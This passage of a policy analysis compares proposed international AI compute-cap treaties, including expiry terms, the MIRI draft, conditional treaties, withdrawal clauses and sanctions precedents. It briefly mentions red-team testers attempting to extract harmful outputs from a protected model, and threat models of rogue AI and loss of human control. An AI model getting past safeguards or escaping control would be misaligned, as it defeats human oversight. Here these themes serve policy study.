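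Only progress in preparedness rates high on accuracy. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both safety research and society's readiness for problems such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. A council of experts could judge whether the danger had fallen far enough, but governments might dislike leaving such a broad judgement to a council that weighed the risks differently than they did. Narrower tests could require AI systems with mathematically proven safety properties, or a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings.

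Another test could require that paid testers be unable to get harmful answers from a model. Finke describes one trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours on a protected system and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers later opened a challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Finke does not recommend any of these tests as sufficient.

Nobody can yet write down the most accurate condition for relaxing the agreement, so the recommendation is a five-year term, during which an organisation created by the parties would draft relaxation conditions. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree on conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

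Finke's model is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. States first promised research under the convention, then agreed binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so the cap would bind from the first day, and states would leave only the conditions for relaxing it to be agreed later.

A signatory could also withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke has in mind an outside state that acquires enough chips to reach the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building began would be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.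 Good worldwide monitoring of chips would let signatories detect such a state sooner and accept a longer notice period. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The proposal is weakest in the fifth year, when a government that no longer wanted to be bound could reject every draft condition, refuse the extension and let the agreement expire. Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, yet the fallback is a time limit, which rates low on accuracy. Finke suggests that a designated group of signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity seemed unlikely, but it is hard to imagine either the United States or China accepting a group that could outvote it.

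### The last year of a term

Critics of expiry dates worry about the period just before the date, when a state that expects the agreement to end anyway has little to lose by breaking it early.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma can show how serious this is. Suppose a state that cheats alone now gets 5 a year instead of 4, while each state still gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. Each government values a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year. A breach is always discovered by the end of the year and rules out renewal. If neither state cheats, they renew with probability p. Once the agreement lapses for any reason, they never cooperate again and each gets 1 a year.

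In the last year of a term, a state that cheats gains an extra 2 at once and gives up its chance of a new term. Let W be the value of entering a new term, over and above the 1 a year that it would get from racing. If terms last one year, each brings an extra 2 and the chance of another:

W = 2 + 0.9pW, so W = 2 / (1 − 0.9p)

Complying is worthwhile if the value today of a possible renewal, 0.9pW, is at least 2. Substituting for W gives 1.8p ≥ 2 − 1.8p, so p must be at least 2/3.6, or about 56 percent.

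A five-year term brings an extra 2 in each of five years before the next renewal:

W = 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) + 0.9⁵pW = 8.19 + 0.59pW

The condition is still 0.9pW ≥ 2, so p must now be at least 2/8.55, or about 23 percent. Renewal now secures five more years of cooperation instead of one, so a smaller chance of renewal is enough to keep the parties complying.

AI might make cheating far more attractive than this. If a year of unanswered training also gave the cheater a lead worth about 0.9 in every later year, cheating alone would be worth about 13. The immediate gain over complying would be 10, and p would have to be at least 10/13.28, or about 75 percent, even with five-year terms.

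| Length of term | Renewal chance needed if cheating alone pays 5 | If it pays 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 93% |
| 3 years | 32% | 82% |
| 5 years | 23% | 75% |
| 10 years | 16% | 66% |

The results conflict with the insurance argument. A government unsure of its bargain wants a short term, but a shorter term requires more confidence in renewal. If a lead in AI were lasting, the three-year version of the example agreement would require a better than 80% chance of renewal. That is a high bar for governments that have so far failed to put a shared reporting line into operation.

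Cheating may also spread to earlier years. If p is below the threshold, both states cheat in the last year. Neither then has any future cooperation to lose by cheating the year before, so they cheat in that year too, and so on for every earlier year. In the model, an agreement that is certain to end after five years fails in the first. Finke's two-year extension would have the same problem if everyone knew that no agreement could follow it.

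Real governments are unlikely to reason so relentlessly, and the model leaves out much else. It assumes that cheating is always detected. With the 0.8 chance of detection used earlier, the five-year thresholds rise to about 28 and 85 percent. It also assumes that each state trusts the other to comply in the last year. A state that doubts this has a further reason to cheat, because if the other cheats, it gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by complying.

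Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It includes no penalty apart from the loss of cooperation, and it leaves out the chance that the parties will revive a lapsed agreement with those who complied with it. It also treats p as fixed, although governments can influence it through their behaviour and the way they organise the renewal.

### Making the end less dangerous

Advocates can reply that the parties should settle renewal well before the last year. Suppose they hold talks in each of the last three years of a five-year term, and each round has a 40 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one round succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent, and a success secures the next term before the current one expires.

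The difficulty comes after two rounds of talks have failed, when only the 40 percent chance of a new agreement remains. That chance is enough to deter cheating if a party that cheats alone gets 5. If it gets 13, even a new agreement certain to last forever would be worth only 20, so the chance of reaching one would be worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 20 = 7.2, less than the gain of 10 from cheating. Early talks also leave the parties less time to learn how the agreement is working, which was the reason for having a short term.

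The parties could instead stagger the expiry dates, so that a state that cheats near the end of the cap still has something to lose. Suppose access to foreign chips is worth 1 a year to China, and exporters promise to continue it for three years after the cap ends if China has complied to the last day. If China breached in the last year, it would lose 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4, which is more than the gain of 2 even with no hope of renewal. That loss would not deter a state that expected to gain 10. The exporters would also be supplying a rival that was no longer under any cap, and the United States would need some later benefit of its own to deter it from cheating.

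Staggered expiry dates may be more useful for inspections. When the START nuclear arms treaty expired in 2009, the United States lost its on-site inspections in Russia for more than a year. If the technical body's mandate outlasted the cap by two years, each side could at least see what the other was training and might feel less pressure to assume the worst.

Penalties should outlast the cap as well. The snapback procedure takes up to 65 days, so if a violator began a prohibited run two months before the expiry date, the agreement could end before the chip controls returned. The parties can close this gap by agreeing that a complaint about an earlier breach remains valid after expiry and that any resulting penalty runs for its full length.

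A state can also prepare for the agreement's expiry without breaking any rule. While the chip controls are suspended, a Chinese company could buy a million chips and use them lawfully to serve customers. At the speeds assumed for the example agreement, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP less than three days after the cap expired, and one ten times larger within a month. A rival with 100,000 chips would need about ten months for the larger run. Finke expects developers to prepare this way if they are confident that the agreement will not be renewed, and suggests that the agreement may have to limit preparation too.

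Limits on preparation could restrict how many chips a company connects at one site, or require it to declare planned runs a year ahead. The parties could also raise the cap in steps after expiry, for instance to 3 × 10^26 FLOP for six months and then to 10^27, to reduce the advantage of being ready on the first day. But a government that had just refused to renew might not respect the steps. Limits on preparation are also harder to enforce than the cap itself, as Finke acknowledges, and inspectors would have to judge what a company intended to do with chips it was already using for ordinary business.

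## The case for an open-ended agreement with conditions for relaxing it

An open-ended agreement keeps its limits in place until the parties agree that the conditions for relaxing them have been met, so companies have no expiry date to prepare for. Supporters argue that nobody knows today when it will be safe to train more powerful AI. Any date the negotiators chose would therefore be a guess, and ending the limits too early could be disastrous.

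### A danger without an end date

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, which they think could take decades. Researchers would first have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend for it. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but worry that it might not be enough. Governments that had prepared for a long halt could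 still decide to shorten it.

A simple model shows how much an expiry date could cost. Suppose researchers have a 5 percent chance of solving the problem in any year, and each year without a solution brings a 3 percent chance that a major power leaves and the race resumes. The chance P that the solution comes first is then

P = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.97 × P

which gives about 64 percent. If the agreement also expires every five years, with an 80 percent chance of renewal each time, P falls to about 46 percent.

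These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If permanent limits made governments restless and raised the yearly chance of a departure from 3 percent to a little over 6 percent, the open-ended agreement would lose its advantage. The advantage also shrinks if the problem is easier than MIRI believes. With a 30 percent chance of a solution each year, P is 93 percent without expiry dates and 90 percent with them.

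### The MIRI draft

The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap in the example agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. Companies could keep using these models but add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the prohibited level.

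A fixed cap would loosen every year without anyone voting to relax it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve in five years what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. This matters more the longer an agreement lasts. To counter it, the draft would restrict research into better training methods and allow officials to lower the cap.

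An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor permitted runs and propose new thresholds, which either council member could veto. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The parties would meet every three years to review the agreement, which would continue even if they agreed on nothing.

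Deadlock keeps the cap in place, as supporters of an open-ended agreement want, but it also stops the parties from lowering the cap when better algorithms have made it too high. And because the council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, either power could block surprise inspections of its own sites.

Article XII deals with violators, including states outside the agreement. A party with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to announce its target and when it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Under snapback, a known penalty returns after a fixed period, whereas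 under Article XII each government decides what response is proportionate. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but presumably it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's consent.

Under Article XV, the agreement has unlimited duration. A party may leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable, so the other parties can certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It remains subject to Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the precedents they could readily find.

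In an earlier treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, an international agency would have supervised a country's withdrawal. The 2025 draft shares that job between the technical body and the members of the Executive Council. If the United States or China withdrew, it would presumably keep its seat and veto until the 12 months ended, so it could obstruct the process. Only the threat of Protective Actions would then push it to comply.

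### Does the draft have an exit plan?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI. A single development project would have to proceed cautiously under worldwide monitoring. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

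These conditions appear in the explanation that accompanies the draft, but the articles on revision and duration leave the decision to the Executive Council. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place after the world had met every condition. Most of the conditions concern preparedness, which Finke rated as the most accurate basis for relaxing a limit, but they are too vague for an official to tell how many experts have to agree or how many dissenters the council may ignore.

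Some critics would rather continue AI development slowly under international control, and they complain that the draft has no good exit plan. They expect systems somewhat more capable than today's to speed up safety research, so a halt on building them would also delay the research that is supposed to end the halt. They also doubt that such an agreement could last for thirty years, and some report that it often breaks down in their war games.

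Defenders answer that the council could approve more powerful systems once developers produced credible evidence of safety, and that people who know more than we do now should decide what counts as credible. Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI can be trusted with the hardest research problems, because early systems may be too weak to solve them quickly and stronger ones may be impossible to control.

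In the earlier model, P would rise from 64 to 79 percent if more capable AI assistants doubled the yearly chance of a solution to 10 percent. But building and using those assistants could also bring a risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure at present. If that risk were above about 3.4 percent a year, the critics' plan would do worse than the halt.

### A treaty that halts training only when danger appears

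The Conditional AI Safety Treaty takes the opposite default and lets training continue until someone judges it too dangerous. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed it in TIME in November 2024. The idea builds on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect once a specified dangerous ability appears in an AI system. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with others, had recommended such commitments earlier that year.

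*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold that would trigger audits instead of a ban. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. Thresholds in the earlier proposals the paper reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during its development, with at least some access to its internal workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and its procedures for managing risk. The treaty is conditional because governments would have to make a developer pause only if the institutes determined that its model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse or loss of human control. The Observatory wrote in TIME that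 all AI then in existence was far below the danger level, so the treaty would not have required a pause in 2024.

Such an agreement depends heavily on whether the institutes can recognise the danger. The TIME article suggests allowing a model if its developer can show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002 percent a year. If ten companies each ran at that limit for fifty years, the total risk would be about 1 percent. But current tests can't measure risk that precisely. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote Britain's institute acknowledging that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

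The provisions also leave it unclear whether training could continue while an institute cannot tell if a model's risk is acceptable. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but the duty to pause arises only when they determine that it is unacceptable. Developers would presumably argue that training could continue. A treaty that required a pause until the institute was satisfied would be much closer to the MIRI draft.

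| | MIRI draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training above the threshold | Prohibited | Allowed with audits |
| What starts a halt | The agreement takes effect | Safety institutes find an unacceptable risk |
| What ends it | Consensus of the Executive Council | Not specified, presumably the institutes' approval |
| Terms for leaving | 12 months' notice and surrender of AI hardware | None listed |

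### What withdrawal clauses have prevented

The language on extraordinary events in Article XV of the MIRI draft comes from older arms control treaties, two of which show how such a clause works when a government uses it.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it stated which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* explains. By 2001, President George W. Bush wanted to test missile defences that the treaty prohibited. His administration failed to get Russia's approval for the tests and gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001).

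The Arms Control Association reported that the American note cited countries and non-state groups seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. These reasons concerned third parties and did not depend on any Russian breach. Russia could dispute them but had no means of making the United States stay, so the duty to state reasons did little more than produce an explanation.

The notice period prevented the United States from carrying out the prohibited tests for six months, as the Associated Press noted at the time. But it did not change Bush's mind, and Russia had no urgent need for the delay. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. He said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. A state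 whose rival left an AI agreement might have no similar assurance of its security.

North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty went worse. Finke recounts that North Korea gave notice in 1993 and reversed the decision before the three-month notice period ended. The notice period probably helped by giving diplomats time to negotiate. But North Korea treated the reversal as a suspension. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it had already served all but the last day of its notice and could leave almost at once.

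This time North Korea cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty, but this did not prevent the 2006 nuclear test. Scher and colleagues treat the UN sanctions that followed the test as a precedent for acting against a state that has left an agreement, though they concede that the sanctions did not stop the weapons programme.

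Requiring a new notice period after any suspension of a withdrawal could close the loophole North Korea used. Deciding who should judge a government's reasons for leaving is harder. If the other parties can reject those reasons, the withdrawal clause no longer protects a government that has honestly changed its mind, but if they cannot, a government can cite almost anything.

Negotiators could also leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty without one generally cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state could still invoke an unforeseen fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that one likely case is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has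 a more limited restriction, which prevents a party at war from completing its withdrawal until the conflict ends.

Legal restrictions matter less, though, if the leaving state already has the hardware. At the speeds assumed for the example agreement, a country with 100,000 chips could pass the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. A 12-month notice period helps only if the other parties use it to remove those chips or prepare for the consequences, which is why Article XV requires so much. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time could be too short if the chips still exist. Destroying the chips and the industry that makes them might extend it to a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they use now.

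The parties could also reduce what a state gains by leaving in other ways, such as chip licences that lapse without the other side's approval. Scher and colleagues also mention "killswitches" that would let each power permanently disable the other's chip clusters, and moving key hardware to third countries, where the hosts could seize it. They leave these measures out of the draft. A rival could use a killswitch against a country that had broken no rule.

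### Would a great power sign?

States are usually more reluctant to join an agreement that is harder to leave. Finke expects governments to change their views on AI faster than their views in other fields, and so to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out. The MIRI draft gives states a legal right to withdraw, but a state that did so would lose its AI data centres and could still be attacked if it tried to rebuild them. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept those terms today.

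The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much this objection matters. P was 64 percent for the open-ended agreement and 46 percent for one that expired every five years. If governments had a 50 percent chance of signing the expiring version, supporters would be right to hold out for the open-ended one only if governments had at least a 36 percent chance of signing it, because a lower chance would outweigh the benefit of avoiding renewals.

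Scher and colleagues agree that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025. They wrote their draft for a time when leaders see superintelligence as a threat to their own countries. They expect signatories to want access to chips for existing AI models, and their draft would deny outsiders that access. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) adds that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a near miss. It also describes a gradual route. The two governments would first track their own chips and exchange limited information, then notify each other of major training runs, and later test verification methods together before accepting binding limits.

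This reply is more convincing for small states than for the United States and China, the two that matter most. According to MIRI, the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A small country that left the agreement could easily lose its supply of chips, and China might lose much of its own. The United States would be far better placed to keep buying them, so its main reason to stay would have to be fear of what others, or its own companies, might build once the agreement had collapsed.

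## The case for relying on shared interest rather than penalties

Some scholars think that shared interests hold agreements together far more than penalties do. Rival powers could share one such interest, the fear of what others might build. If the scholars are right, negotiators should worry less about how a snapback clause works and more about whether each side wants the agreement, can carry it out and can see that the other is carrying it out.

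### Why most breaches may not be cheating

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the general argument in *On Compliance* (1993). They assume that states usually intend to keep their treaties, but admit that nobody can prove it. For example, they see no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

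They do give reasons to find the assumption plausible. Officials have too little time to reconsider every treaty, so they follow the existing rule unless something important changes. States can refuse to sign treaties that harm them, and they usually work their interests into the text during long negotiations. Officials also feel bound by law, so anyone who proposes an open violation has to win over sceptical colleagues.

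If states mostly intend to comply, most breaches must have another cause. Chayes and Chayes blame unclear rules, weak capacity and delay. For example, four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it restricted. Most of those that failed to report were developing countries that needed technical help to do it.

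Sanctions would not have given those countries the staff they lacked. Chayes and Chayes also consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They prefer settling disputes over what the rules mean, helping weaker governments and making each party's conduct visible. When a government still resists, the others should keep demanding explanations until it has run out of excuses and must either comply or openly defy the treaty.

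Their best example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, but this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar tracked objects in space. After years of argument, Moscow acknowledged the violation and agreed to eliminate the radar. The United States never seriously tried to leave the treaty over the violation.

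The United States backed persuasion with pressure, though, by linking the radar to progress on future arms agreements. The Soviet Union therefore had something to lose by keeping it. In another case that Chayes and Chayes discuss, Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. They accept coercion in egregious cases, so their argument is that most breaches call for something milder.

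The example agreement would probably produce many breaches of the milder kind. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and another then adds 4 × 10^25. It might be unclear under the rules whether this counts as one run above the cap or two below it. A small member state might have a large data centre but no official who can interpret its records. Another state might need a year to pass the law that binds its companies. Restoring chip controls would not solve any of these problems, but the technical body could solve most of them by ruling on unclear cases, lending engineers to weaker regulators and allowing a transition period.

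Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit. The Soviet radar was tolerable because it did not give the Soviet Union a working missile defence. A compute cap leaves less room for tolerance because one concealed training run could give a state the lead the cap was supposed to prevent, although twenty late reports may do little harm.

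### When a race endangers every racer

The AI version of the argument does address deliberate breaches. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They also assume that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care above all about their own survival. They take these assumptions from people who want the United States to race, and argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

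A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leading country's data centres before the project was finished. The leading country might also lose control of its own AI system, because only a very rapid jump in ability could produce a decisive lead, and such a jump would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if those methods worked, the few people in command of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

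Katzke and Futerman therefore replace the prisoner's dilemma with a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their published table fits this description only if the second number in each pair belongs to the row player.) Each state now prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will.

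Let q be the probability that the other state holds back. Restraint is the better choice if

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

which means that q must exceed 1/9, or about 11 percent. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence.

Katzke and Futerman also describe an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds. If inspections lowered its estimate for China to 5 percent, it would wait, even without the threat of a penalty.

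The result depends heavily on how a leader values racing alone. If a safe victory is worth 20 and a failed attempt 0, Katzke and Futerman's payoff of 2 implies a 10 percent chance of winning safely. A more optimistic leader would need more confidence that the other side would hold back before doing the same.

| Believed chance of winning safely alone | Payoff from racing alone | Confidence in the other side needed for restraint |
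|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 11% |
| 30% | 6 | 20% |
| 45% | 9 | 50% |
| Above 50% | Above 10 | No level is enough |

Above 50 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A leader who believes that the engineers can control the system and that the rival will not dare to attack reaches that point even if those beliefs are wrong. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that governments understand the danger.

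Katzke and Futerman see little need for formal enforcement, partly because they think the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". But a state that holds back because it fears an attack on its data centres is still responding to a penalty, one that is outside the treaty and has no agreed trigger or limit.

### High compliance may mean easy promises

The best-known reply to Chayes and Chayes is Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding did any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and in a district that made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her own district's orchestras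 now play easier music.

States also choose which treaties to sign, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance without enforcement may therefore show only that the treaties required little change from states. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done.

In one model, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If either cheats, the other raises its tariffs again for a set number of periods. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even endless retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a very demanding compute cap could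 face the same problem.

The historical record offers some support for relying on shared interest. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers the two sides already had or were building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions credited to the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it.

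As trade agreements became more demanding, their enforcement became stronger. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block a panel's ruling. Under the World Trade Organization, only a unanimous vote could block one. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this change. The timing is consistent with this, but a few cases are not enough to establish that deeper commitments required stronger enforcement.

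They also find breaches that neither confusion about the rules nor a limited ability to comply can explain. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships in the 1920s and 1930s, yet Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 percent larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

Both camps cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954, these limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Inspectors could rarely check, and ships discharged at least three times the legal amount. In 1978, governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that a ship pumps overboard, and almost every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to the rule being easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain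 a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The equipment rule and the power to detain ships were introduced together, so the case can't show which mattered more. It suggests that an AI agreement might do better to regulate equipment, such as by limiting how many chips a site may connect, than to count computing operations after the fact.

The hardest cases for Downs and colleagues are the arms agreements made around the end of the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and START cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent, yet neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that these agreements may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet political system that had driven the arms race was disappearing. That is plausible, but a similar reply could explain away almost any deep agreement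 that survived without penalties.

States may be punished for breaching a treaty even if it has no penalty clause. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai reads the evidence as showing that states complied with some US-Soviet agreements partly because they expected punishment for a dramatic breach. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If such a change reduces the gain from cheating, even a demanding agreement may need little enforcement. Katzke and Futerman believe that superintelligence is such a change.

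### The shared interest in a compute cap

The example agreement would become more demanding every year even if nobody amended it. Suppose that without the cap the largest training run would reach 4 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year and grow fourfold each year after that. The cap would hold companies to a quarter of the uncapped level in the first year and one sixty-fourth of it in the third. Good compliance at the start would therefore be weak evidence of compliance in the third year, when a violator would have far more to gain. The current US-China dialogue is even weaker evidence, because it requires the two governments to give up almost nothing.

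The shared interest also weakens if leaders think a lead would be decisive and they could win it safely. Daley argues that a leading state that believes this would have no incentive to join even an arrangement that only monitored training, because monitoring would warn its rivals and erode its advantage. A state that is behind might welcome the same arrangement. Under the example agreement, China could then accept the cap for reassurance while the United States saw it as giving away a victory, and better inspections would not remove that difference.

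The pattern of breaches might settle the dispute, though compliance figures alone could not. If Chayes and Chayes are right, breaches should cluster where rules are vague and regulators are weak, and should become rarer as the technical body clarifies the rules and sends help. Downs and colleagues would expect more breaches of clear rules by capable states, especially as the cap falls further below what companies could otherwise train. Testing the trust dilemma would require a state that was ahead and confident that its rival was complying. If that state kept its own companies under the cap even though no penalty could hurt it much, this would be strong evidence for Katzke and Futerman's view. Secret preparations for a larger training run would be evidence against it.

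Leaders' statements so far point in both directions. Bessent described the dialogue with China as a guard against shared risks, according to The Straits Times, but Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A president who valued racing alone at only 2 and mutual restraint at 10 would have little reason to protect that lead.

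## Does automatic return hold when major powers object?

The UN Security Council has suspended sanctions on Haiti, the former Yugoslavia and Iran while providing for their return. No major power tried to stop the sanctions on Haiti from returning, and nobody triggered the clause for Yugoslavia. Russia and China deny that the sanctions on Iran ever came back, so the Iran case provides nearly all the evidence on what happens when major powers object. The case is easy to misread because sanctions can return in law without every state applying them, and may not change the target's behavior even when states do apply them.

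### Haiti and Bosnia

Soldiers led by General Raoul Cédras overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. The Council imposed an oil and arms embargo in June 1993, and within weeks Cédras agreed to let Aristide return by 30 October. In August the Council suspended the embargo through Resolution 861 and said it was ready to end the suspension at once if the Secretary-General reported that the Haitian authorities were not honouring the agreement. Ending the suspension still required a Council decision, so the clause was weaker than the one Iran later accepted.

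On 11 October a hostile crowd in Port-au-Prince kept an American ship carrying troops for a UN mission from docking. Two days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 873, under which the embargo would return just before midnight on 18 October unless the Secretary-General first reported full compliance. He did not report compliance, so the embargo returned.

Cédras stayed in power for another eleven months, even though the sanctions had returned within about a week of the breach with the support of every permanent member. The Council extended the sanctions to almost all trade in May 1994 and authorised the use of force in July. Cédras agreed to step down only in September, when American troops were already in the air, and Aristide returned on 15 October 1994.

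In September 1994, the Security Council began a small experiment in the former Yugoslavia by suspending restrictions on flights and sport for limited periods, the first two of 100 days each. The suspension depended on Belgrade keeping its border with Bosnian Serb territory closed. If the Secretary-General reported that it had not, the restrictions would return on the fifth working day after the report unless the Council decided otherwise.

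The UN Security Council used the same method for the peace settlement a year later. Resolution 1022 immediately suspended the remaining economic sanctions on Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro. If Yugoslavia failed to sign the peace agreement when the other parties were ready to, the sanctions would return on the fifth day after the Secretary-General reported the failure. After the signing, either the High Representative, a civilian who oversaw the settlement, or the commander of the NATO-led force could start the return by reporting that Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serbs were significantly failing to meet their obligations. The suspension would end on the fifth day after the Council received the report, unless the Council decided otherwise based on the nature of the breach.

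Russia, Belgrade's main sympathiser on the Council, could not on its own have secured a decision to keep the relief, but it still let *Security Council resolution 1022 (1995)* pass. The UN's catalogue entry lists 14 votes in favour, none against and one abstention. Relief began at once, which presumably mattered more to Belgrade and its supporters than sanctions that might never return.

Neither official used the power, but in the summer of 1996 Western governments threatened to bring the sanctions back while pressing the indicted Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić to leave office. He gave up his posts in July. Bosnia held elections in September, and the Council ended the sanctions for good on 1 October. The threat may have helped to remove Karadžić, but NATO also had tens of thousands of soldiers in the country.

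The Bosnian timetable would suit an AI agreement better than the Iranian one. At the speeds assumed for the example agreement, a violator with 100,000 chips could complete about a sixth of a cap-sized run in five days, and more than two such runs in 65 days. But the five days began only when the report arrived, and the commander's report had to pass through political authorities first.

### Iran and the failed American attempt

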